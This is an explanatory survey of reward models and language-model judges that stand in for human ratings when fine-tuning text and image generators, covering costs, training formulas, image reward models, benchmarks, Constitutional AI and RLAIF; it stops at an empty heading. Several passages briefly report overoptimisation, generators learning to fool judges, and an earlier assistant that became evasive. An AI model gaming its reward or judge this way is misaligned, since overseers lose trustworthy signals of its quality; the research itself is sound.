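# Reward models and learned judges as substitutes for human feedback in fine-tuning generative models

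## Why human ratings are replaced by a learned judge

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people some outputs from a model that already generates text or images, then fine-tune the model toward the outputs those people favoured. The technique suits tasks where good output is hard to specify but easy to judge. For example, nobody has a formula for a good summary of a news article, but most readers can say which of two summaries is better.

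In practice, people judge only a small share of the outputs. For the rest, developers train or prompt a second model, called a learned judge, to predict what people would have said. They use these predictions to fine-tune the generator, which papers on reinforcement learning call the policy. Some learned judges are reward models, networks that return a single number for a prompt and an output. Others are LLM judges, language models that grade or compare outputs in words.

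### The price of asking people every time

At each step of this kind of fine-tuning, the generator produces a batch of outputs, each output receives a score, and the training algorithm changes the generator's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A modest run might have 300 steps with 400 outputs each, which requires 120,000 scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, on 256,000 scored responses, in 500 steps of 512 responses each.

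If people had supplied those scores, the whole run would have taken roughly two years to label and cost about $26,000 to $180,000. This estimate assumes one judgement per response and a realistic pace based on *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which documents a nine-month labelling project. Its team of fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, each taking 10 seconds to 5 minutes and costing $0.10 to $0.70. Such a team would need about a working day for each batch of 512 responses.

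A company that trains large models can afford the ratings, but the delay is harder to avoid. The company can't collect ratings in advance, because the algorithm must learn from the ratings of one batch before the generator produces the next. More raters would shorten each wait, but there would still be 500 waits. A second run, with a different learning rate or a larger generator, produces different outputs and needs a new set of ratings.

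Human judgements cost far more than machine judgements, though estimates of the gap vary a good deal. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts a human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00 and one from a language model at $0.001 to $0.01, a difference of at least 50 times. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives about $1 or more for a piece of human preference data as of 2026, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and less than a cent for AI feedback. It also notes that the price of human labour stays roughly constant while models get better and cheaper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection on TikTok, reports actual costs of $416 for 5,000 human labels and $28 for 25,974 labels from GPT-5.2, or about 8 cents and a tenth of a cent per label. Sorting comments into categories is a different task from comparing two outputs, so these figures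 illustrate the gap but don't establish its size for preference data.

### Compare, predict, optimise

The standard answer has three stages, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out for a model that summarises Reddit posts:

1. People compare. For each post, the researchers collect summaries from several sources, the current generator among them, and a person picks the better of two.
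2. A model learns to predict the comparisons. The reward model reads a post and a summary and returns a number, higher for summaries that people would tend to choose.
3. The generator trains on the predictions. It writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the average score.

Developers can then gather comparisons of the improved generator's outputs and repeat the process. People finish their comparisons before each run starts, and during the run each score takes one pass through a neural network.

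Other papers divide the same process differently. Ouyang and colleagues also describe three steps, but in their first, people write example answers for the generator to imitate, and their second includes both the comparisons and the reward model. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) uses the same division and identifies the cost of human preference data as the method's key limitation. One response, which the same paper traces to work from 2022, is to have a language model make the comparisons in the first stage too.

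### Measuring how far the generator has moved

In the third stage developers keep a frozen copy of the generator as it was before this fine-tuning. It is the reference model, and it serves as the point from which they measure drift. The measure is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the fine-tuned generator gives to an output $y$, and $\rho(y)$ for the probability under the reference model. Then

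$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every answer. For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, A and B, which the reference model gives equally often. If the fine-tuned generator gives A 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or $0.53-0.16=0.37$ nats. If it always gave A, the divergence would be $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. If the reference model instead gave A only 1% of the time, a generator that gave A 90% of the time would have a divergence of 3.8 nats, about ten times the 0.37 nats in the first case, because fine-tuning would have made a rare answer common.

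Real outputs number in the billions of billions, so developers estimate the sum by sampling from the fine-tuned generator and averaging the log ratio. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$ for the distance from the reference model when someone draws $n$ outputs from it and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. That distance is about 6 nats for 1,000 outputs and only about 10 nats for 60,000.

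Stiennon and colleagues subtract the drift from the reward. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for output $y$ on prompt $x$, the generator trains on

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\bigl[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\rho(y\mid x)\bigr],$$

where the constant $\beta$ sets the price of a nat. On average the subtracted term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. They give two purposes for it: it discourages the generator from collapsing onto a handful of outputs, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model learned.

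### From simulated robots to chatbots

The modern form of the method started with simulated robots and Atari games rather than text, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). An agent in these settings may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for people to score constantly. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one in three to five seconds. With 700 choices per task, the robots came close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 choices each and the results were less consistent. In Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level.

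Human feedback covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so labels were no longer the overwhelming expense.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Raters chose the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. Five thousand choices were enough to train the generator to write in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% and 86% of the time, respectively. As a control, they trained another generator on scores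 from a ready-made classifier of positive product reviews. Raters preferred the version trained on human choices 77% of the time, so an automatic score for roughly the right quality was a poor replacement for one fitted to human judgements of this task.

For summarisation, the same group used 60,000 human labels and tried to collect them live, retraining the reward model 19 times while the generator trained. Afterwards they recommended collecting labels in batches, because the live system was complicated, a bug in any part of it broke the whole training process, and they often discovered bad labelling only after a run had ended.

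Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, which took labellers thousands of hours. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the task from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers typed in. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

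| Work | Task | Human judgements | Outputs scored in one training run | Outputs per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Style of continuation | 5,000 choices | 2,000,000 | 400 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries | 60,000 choices | 2,000,000 | 33 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 64,832 comparisons | 1,000,000 | 15 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Any instruction | about 33,000 rankings | 256,000 | 8 |

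The numbers in the last column fall quickly, probably in part because the tasks grew broader, and a judge that handles every kind of request needs more examples than one that only rates cheerfulness. The runs also got shorter. But the column understates the saving, because one set of judgements can serve many runs. Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model for generators of three sizes, and one run at each size already produces 768,000 scores in total.

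### Images, and a reason besides cost

Many text-to-image systems are diffusion models, which *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) describes as a learned Markov chain, a sequence of random steps in which each state depends only on the one before. Sampling starts from $x_T$, an array of pure Gaussian noise. At each step, a neural network predicts the noise in the current image $x_t$, given that image, the step number $t$ and the prompt. The sampler removes some of that noise and, in most versions, adds a little new noise to produce $x_{t-1}$. This repeats until it reaches $x_0$, the finished image. The network is pretrained to predict noise that researchers have added to real images. Fine-tuning experiments usually run chains of 50 steps or more, according to *RL for Consistency Models* (2024). The judge scores only the finished image, so in the notation of *Understanding Sampler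 Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025), the reward is $r(x_0,c)$ for prompt $c$ at the end of the chain and zero at every earlier step.

The three stages were applied to images in 2023. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023) kept them almost unchanged. Raters gave yes-or-no verdicts on images from the openly available generator Stable Diffusion, and a reward model learned to predict those verdicts. Fine-tuning then gave more weight to images with a higher predicted reward. *ImageReward* (2023) introduced a general-purpose reward model trained on 136,892 compared pairs of images for 8,878 prompts, which took two months to annotate. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) then treated each denoising step as an action, so that reinforcement learning methods already used for text could be applied to diffusion models.

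Later that year, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) fine-tuned image generators without reinforcement learning. Its method calculates how small changes to the image would change the judge's score. This derivative, the reward gradient, indicates how to alter the image to raise the score, and the method passes it back through the whole sampling procedure to the generator's weights. A neural network can supply this gradient, whereas a human rater, however cheap or quick, can only say which image they prefer. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) makes the same point, noting that a human preference is not directly differentiable but a network that stands in for it, such as ImageReward, is.

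### Proxy, gold and the simulated rater

Training maximises the proxy reward, a score meant to predict the gold reward, which usually means human judgement. After enough training, the proxy reward may keep rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimisation. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so human judgement as a standard is closer to a majority view than to a fixed fact about each output.

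Cost is also a problem for research on the gap between proxy and gold rewards. Gao and colleagues needed precise measurements of the gold reward at many points along many training runs, far more than they could afford to buy from human raters. They therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, had it label all 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They could then use the gold model to score any output. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats that experiment as the closest empirical forerunner of its own work.

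Researchers use a simulated rater in this sense, in place of the human population, to learn how training methods behave, and they may have no interest in the generator that the experiment produces. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator that supplies machine-made comparisons at $6 per thousand, state that their goal is to analyse methods and not to train a good model. A developer who trains a product on a learned judge's verdicts wants a better generator, and so needs the verdicts to be right about that generator's outputs.

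A stand-in can be too consistent for this second job. Gao and colleagues' gold model always marks the output with the higher gold score as better, whereas human raters make mistakes and disagree. Christiano and colleagues tested the difference by running their Atari experiments with both contractors and a synthetic rater that used the true game score. On most of the games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often only as well as a synthetic set 40% smaller. The researchers suggest labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of their work as possible causes. In the driving game Enduro, the agent learned more from human raters than from the score itself, because the raters gave credit for any progress toward passing other cars.

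## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Most reward models start as a network already pretrained on text or images. Developers modify the network to produce a single score, then train it on pairs of outputs that people have compared, so that it scores the preferred output higher. This basic method has changed little since 2020. Reward models differ mainly in who made the comparisons, what they compared and which pretrained network the developers started from.

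### From a ranking to a score

People first compare outputs for the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings because one ranking yields many pairs. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. These pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, a single response could appear in eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in one pass through the data. They solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update, which also required less computation because the network had to process each response only once.

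The last layer of a language model normally produces a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), but a reward model must return a single number for a prompt and a response. Ouyang and colleagues therefore removed that layer and trained the model to output that number. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

Finally, a formula has to connect the numbers to the choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives outputs $a$ and $b$ the scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, then

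$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimises the logistic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. For example, if two summaries score 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, so the model gives the first a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, of being chosen. The loss is $-\log 0.73=0.31$ if the rater chooses the first summary and $-\log 0.27=1.31$ if the rater chooses the second. The correction to the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the unexpected choice changes the scores almost three times as much.

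Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would produce the same probability and the same loss, so the data can't determine where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. Scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable, because raters only compare outputs for the same prompt. The loss would stay the same if every score for one prompt rose by 5 and every score for another fell by 5, so a poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a summary that scores 2. Within a prompt, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so a difference of 1 stands for odds of 2.7 to 1 and a difference of 2 for 7.4 to 1.

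### The ceiling set by raters

A reward model can't predict labellers' choices perfectly if the labellers disagree. Those who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group who supplied none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns only the habits of the labellers it was trained on. They split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those held out, so the model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

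A reward model's maximum possible accuracy can be higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other, though that rate is often treated as the ceiling. Suppose that on every pair a fraction $p$ of raters takes the majority view. Two random raters then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 72.6% when $p$ is about 84%. A model that always predicted the majority view would be right about 84% of the time. But the same agreement rate could come from a mixture of pairs on which everyone agrees and pairs that split raters evenly, in which case the best possible model would be right only 72.6% of the time. Real data fall somewhere between these cases, so the reward model's 72.4% could have been close to the maximum or about 11 points below it.

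Researchers can measure this more directly when several people rate each pair. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, had ten people rank each group of images in their test set. Two people agreed on 78.1% of pairs, while one person matched the averaged ranking on 85.0%. Their reward model, HPSv2, reached 83.3%. It could exceed the agreement between two people because it had learned from many annotators, whose quirks partly cancel out.

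Agreement also depends on what people compare. In the same data, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when the images came from two versions of Stable Diffusion. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar range for summaries, from about 85% down to about 65%. The lowest figure was for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, which were between two samples from a single fine-tuned generator. This is a problem for fine-tuning because the judge has to rank outputs from a single generator, and human labels are noisiest on those comparisons.

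Collecting more labels per pair can raise agreement. Stiennon and colleagues raised agreement with their researchers from 72% to 77% by taking the most common label from three labellers. Removing low-confidence labels or workers with poor agreement rates generally made the reward model less accurate. Clearer instructions can also raise agreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests judges of answers to questions about images, reports that the share of answers on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75% after its developers ran several pilots and rewrote their instructions. Some questions are also easier to agree on than others. In *RMB* (2024), another benchmark, annotators agreed 86% of the time about which response was less harmful but only 70% of the time about which was more helpful.

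### Averaging over people who disagree

People's disagreement can come from carelessness, indecision or a real difference in taste, and a reward model's single score doesn't distinguish between these. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a brightly coloured version of an image and 40% always prefer a muted one. The loss is lowest when the bright version scores $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ higher. The result would be the same if everyone chose the bright version six times out of ten. If people split evenly, the difference is zero, just as it would be for two images that nobody could tell apart.

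Fine-tuning then makes the problem worse. The bright version always scores higher, so a generator trained to maximise this score without a penalty for drift would produce only bright images instead of a 60/40 mix of bright and muted ones. Two people in five would then get the version they like less every time.

In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) studied differences in taste by collecting about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from recent generators, with 15 people rating each image. They trained a reward model that receives information about the viewer as well as the image and prompt. For a new viewer, the model uses 15 images the person has already rated to find the training users with the most similar tastes, then blends those users' learned profiles.

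When two people choose opposite images from the same pair, a model that gives each image a single score is right about one person and wrong about the other, so its accuracy is 50%. On such pairs, the personalised model was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data and 55.2% of the time for new people. Over all pairs, it predicted new people's choices with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, a general-purpose image reward model from 2025. Some of this small gain may come from training on images like those in the test. When the researchers left out pairs that a person had rated almost equally, accuracy rose to nearly 80%, so many of the apparent errors probably came from noise in the ratings.

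Maerten and colleagues then used the reward models to steer an image generator by rewriting its prompts, and collected 7,650 comparisons of the results. On an Elo scale, images optimised for the viewer's own taste scored 1065, images optimised for someone else's scored 1038, and the original images scored 1016. So roughly half of the gain did not depend on whose taste the model followed, and a viewer would choose the image made for them over one made for someone else only about 54% of the time. Images optimised for HPSv3 scored 959, below the originals, which shows that a reward model can predict average preferences fairly well and still be a poor target for optimisation, although the study covered only six users' tastes and 18 prompts.

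Keeping the existing reward models and learning how to weight them for each person takes fewer resources. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits personal weights for five automatic scores, including colourfulness and agreement with the prompt, from a limited number of comparisons. The weighted combination matched simulated users' preferences better than the best single score did.

### Six reward models for images

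The earliest of the common image judges was trained on ratings rather than comparisons. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, used datasets in which people had rated images from 1 to 10, including 250,000 photographs and 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images. The predictor is a linear function of the image's representation in CLIP, an OpenAI network that places images and captions in a shared space, with matching ones close together. Schuhmann chose it over more complex versions with slightly lower error because its rankings looked better to him. The predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so a picture of a cat receives the same score whether the user requested a cat or a bicycle. Its scores also determined which images went into the training data of the first Stable Diffusion.

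ImageReward does take the prompt into account. It builds on BLIP, another pretrained image-and-text network, and uses cross-attention to relate parts of the image to parts of the prompt. A small network then computes the score from the combined features. Some of BLIP's layers had to be frozen during training because the model overfitted quickly. *ImageReward* reports 65.1% accuracy on 6,399 test comparisons, while its annotators agreed with one another 65.3% of the time. The paper also introduced a method for training generators on the reward gradient.

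*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected training data for PickScore through a free web app in which people generated images from their own prompts and chose between two at a time. The training set has 583,747 choices from 4,375 users. Users could declare a tie, in which case the training target is 50% for each image. PickScore is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, and its score is the inner product of the model's representations of the prompt and the image, multiplied by a learned constant. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight GPUs. PickScore predicted the users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers and didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. Random guessing would get 56.8%, because a guess earns half a point if either it or the user's answer is a tie, but not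 both.

HPSv2 also fine-tunes CLIP, but on paid annotators' choices. Wu and colleagues collected 798,090 choices from 57 annotators, who compared images from nine generators and real photographs. They used ChatGPT to remove style words from the prompts, because about 15% of the prompts in their main source named one fantasy artist, Greg Rutkowski. HPSv2's successor, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), uses a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input. It was trained on comparisons of images from newer generators and high-quality photographs. Most pairs were each judged by 9 to 19 people, and the researchers kept only pairs on which annotators agreed strongly, so the model learned little about images that divide people.

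HPSv3 also changes the loss. It predicts a mean and an uncertainty for each score, then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the distributions of the two scores being compared, so an uncertain score produces a less confident prediction. This added 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on the researchers' own test set, HPDv3. The choice of pretrained network had a much larger effect. Accuracy was 63.5% with CLIP, 66.3% with a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model and 76.9% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

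A more recent alternative is to build the judge from an image generator. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has about 8 billion parameters. It adds a very small amount of noise to each image, because Stable Diffusion was trained on noisy images. It then feeds the activations of four of the model's layers into a small network that produces the score. It uses the same mixture of training data as HPSv3. When the judge and the generator being judged share the same compressed image format, the judge can score an image without decoding it first, which makes it 1.65 times as fast as HPSv3.

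The table gives the percentage of human choices predicted correctly, as reported by Yang and colleagues. "HPDv2" and "HPDv3" are the test sets for HPSv2 and HPSv3.

| Reward model | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
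| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| DiT-Reward | 77.6 | 85.6 | 66.7 | 67.0 |

HPSv3's accuracy on Pick-a-Pic is in dispute. Ma and colleagues report 72.8%, but Yang and colleagues got 65.1% when they ran the released model under the official Pick-a-Pic procedure. If the lower figure is right, PickScore still best predicts the choices of its own web app's users after three years, even though several much larger models have come out since. HPSv2's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 65.3% on images from newer generators, which suggests that reward models go out of date.

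The LAION predictor scores 76.8% on HPDv2, beating ImageReward without using the prompt. Most choices in that dataset must therefore be predictable from the images' appearance alone.

### Good taste, poor counting

This may explain a weakness that *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in all the popular image reward models. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in style as well as content, so high accuracy on ordinary test pairs doesn't show whether a model can check the content. The researchers therefore paired one image with two prompts, one correct and one subtly wrong. A reward model passes if it scores the correct prompt higher, which it would do 50% of the time by guessing.

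| Model | Which object has which role | Spatial relations | Counting | Object added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 56.8 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 96.1 |
| PickScore | 54.6 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 81.6 |
| HPSv2 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 56.2 | 91.9 |
| HPSv3 | 66.9 | 79.1 | 62.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without preference training | 83.4 | 89.2 | 70.5 | 98.3 |

The older models can usually detect that a prompt mentions something missing from the image, but they are close to chance at judging where things are and how many there are, so they would be of little use in teaching a generator to put a cup to the left of a plate. PickScore's developers had already noticed that it sometimes chose the prettier image over the one that matched the prompt. HPSv3 is better at most of this, but much worse than the vision-language model in the last row. That model's score is just its estimated probability of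 answering "yes" when asked whether the image is a good one for the prompt.

Su and colleagues conclude that training on preferences weakens abilities the network already had. Part of the gap in the table may come from a difference between base models, because they say HPSv3 started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Ma and colleagues say it started from the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B. But Su and colleagues also found a loss of ability when they fine-tuned a smaller model themselves and tested it before and after. Neither changing fewer weights nor averaging the original and fine-tuned weights made much difference. Training the probability of "yes" directly preserved most of the visual ability but lowered accuracy on preferences by about 2 points.

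To solve this, they added training pairs of the same kind as the test, each with one image and two prompts. They made these pairs without new human labels, using existing datasets of questions about images. The resulting reward model improved on both preferences and visual understanding. On GenEval, which checks whether generated images contain the right objects in the right numbers and places, it raised results by an average of 4.0% when used for best-of-n and 5.5% when used for reinforcement learning.

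Other 2026 models divide the judgement into parts. In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026), a vision-language model compares every pair of images in a group on several fixed dimensions and on others it selects to suit the prompt. An image's reward depends on the share of comparisons it wins, not on an absolute score. Others still rely on large amounts of data, such as the reward model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), which was trained on about 5 million pairs of votes from the Arena website.

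### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of outputs where they already know which is better, and report how often the model scores the better one higher. RewardBench (2024), the first broad benchmark of this kind for text, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each, covering chat, safety and reasoning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared benchmark scores with the quality of generators trained using the reward models, and found a negative correlation among the top reward models.

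*RewardBench 2* (2025) makes the task harder and closer to actual use. It has new human-written prompts, and the reward model must pick the best of more than two responses, as in best-of-n sampling. With four responses, a random choice is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a pair. The benchmark covers several skills and marks responses by correctness, whereas some others measure agreement with human preferences.

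Benchmarks for images and video tend to separate the qualities that a single preference mixes together. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), MJ-Bench tests agreement with the prompt, safety, image quality and social bias. *Omni-Reward* (2025) also lists GenAI-Bench for images and VideoGen-RewardBench for video. VideoGen-RewardBench covers visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. For image editing, *EditScore* (2025) introduced EditReward-Bench, which covers 13 kinds of edit with outputs from 11 editing models. The benchmark tests whether a judge can tell if an edit followed the instruction and left the rest of the image unchanged. For general preferences, developers still mostly report results on the four test sets in the first table, where the best recent result on HPDv3 is DiT-Reward's 77.6%.

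Reward models with similar accuracy can rank images differently. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) trained three predictors to select images that would score well on HPSv2. The selected images also scored higher than ordinary ones on HPSv3 and PickScore for at least half of 100 prompts. But on ImageReward, the ordinary images scored higher for more than half of the prompts.

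Yang and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large once with HPSv3 and once with DiT-Reward, two reward models trained on the same data whose scores on HPDv3 differed by less than a point. GPT-5 graded the DiT-Reward images 7.41 on average and the HPSv3 images 7.18. The DiT-Reward images were more realistic and detailed, while the HPSv3 images followed the prompt slightly better. Both runs went wrong late in training. HPSv3 pushed the generator toward garish colours and high contrast, and DiT-Reward pushed it toward muted colours and faces that weren't in the prompt.

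## Language models as judges

A general language model can grade outputs without new human labels. Developers describe the task in a prompt, add one or two outputs and ask for a verdict. They can then train a reward model on many verdicts or use each verdict directly as the reward.

### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic were the first to train a chatbot this way. They wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. Their earlier assistant often gave evasive replies because crowdworkers had rewarded such replies. For the new one, the researchers wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, instead of collecting human labels for harm. Under one principle, the better response is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

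The researchers had a chatbot criticise and rewrite its own harmful responses, then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten versions. This model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts. For each pair, the researchers gave a language model a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the responses labelled (A) and (B). They took its probabilities for the two options, rescaled them to add up to 1 and used the results as labels. They then trained a reward model on these labels and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so the language model replaced people only in judging harmlessness.

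These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. But when the language model reasoned step by step first, it usually settled on one option before giving its answer, so the probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave the best results. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% target corresponds to a score difference of only 0.41, so no single label could push two scores far apart.

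Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant significantly less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison was somewhat biased towards the new method, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer responses that weren't evasive, whereas the people who gave the older labels had no such instruction. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

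In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 to label pairs of responses and the smallest as the generator. People preferred summaries from the generator trained on AI labels to the starting model's 71% of the time, and summaries from the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. When people compared the two trained generators with each other, they preferred each equally often. In a dialogue test, 88% of responses were harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human labels. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

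The largest labeller agreed with human choices on 78.0% of summary pairs, and the smallest on 62.7%. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73–77% agreement between people on the same dataset. This comparison favours the model, because they tested it only on pairs where the human annotators had been confident. Despite its lower agreement with people, the smallest labeller was almost as useful for training. The generator trained on its labels beat the starting model 68% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the 71% achieved with the largest labeller. This may be because a reward model can average out random labelling errors.

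### Grades, comparisons and their cost

Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model. In this version, a language model grades each output from 1 to 10 during training. The reward isn't the grade the model would write but the average over all possible grades, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x).$$

If the judge gives one summary a 20% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 30% of an 8, the expected score is 7.1. If the chances for another summary are 30%, 50% and 20%, its expected score is 6.9. The most likely grade is 7 for both, but the first summary has the higher expected score.

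With the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, people preferred the directly graded generator to the one trained through a reward model 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from outputs of the original generator and goes out of date as the generator changes. On helpful dialogue, people preferred the trained generator to the starting one 66% of the time, even though the starting generator was the same model as the judge. However, direct grading requires running the language model on every output, so using a much larger labeller is more practical when developers label a dataset once and train a reward model on it.

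A judge that compares outputs in pairs doesn't have to keep a scoring scale consistent, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of outputs. A set of $n$ outputs contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and many developers have the judge compare each pair in both orders.

| Format | Calls for $n$ outputs | 8 outputs | 64 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade per output | $n$ | 8 | 64 |
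| Every pair, one order | $n(n-1)/2$ | 28 | 2,016 |
| Every pair, both orders | $n(n-1)$ | 56 | 4,032 |
| Rubric of 10 criteria, one call per criterion | $10n$ | 80 | 640 |
| Rubric of 10 criteria, one call per output | $n$ | 8 | 64 |

Grading the responses from InstructGPT's training run one at a time would take 256,000 grades, while comparing every pair within groups of eight, in both orders, would take about 1.8 million comparisons. A developer who needs only the best of $n$ outputs can run a knockout tournament, which takes $n-1$ comparisons.

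Reasoning adds computation to every call, because the judge may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before its verdict. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it raised agreement with people by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when the prompt was otherwise basic. Newer judges are trained to reason. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to write out a discussion between several evaluators before deciding. It scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, while four judges with 70 billion parameters scored 63% to 67%. But its training still required human labels, which the researchers used to select the discussions. Generators can also learn to fool judges that reason.

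Most typed decision models are language models that developers have fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed answer in one pass, without writing any text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found them 37 times cheaper than ordinary LLM judges from 2026, but more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

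### AlpacaFarm's simulated raters

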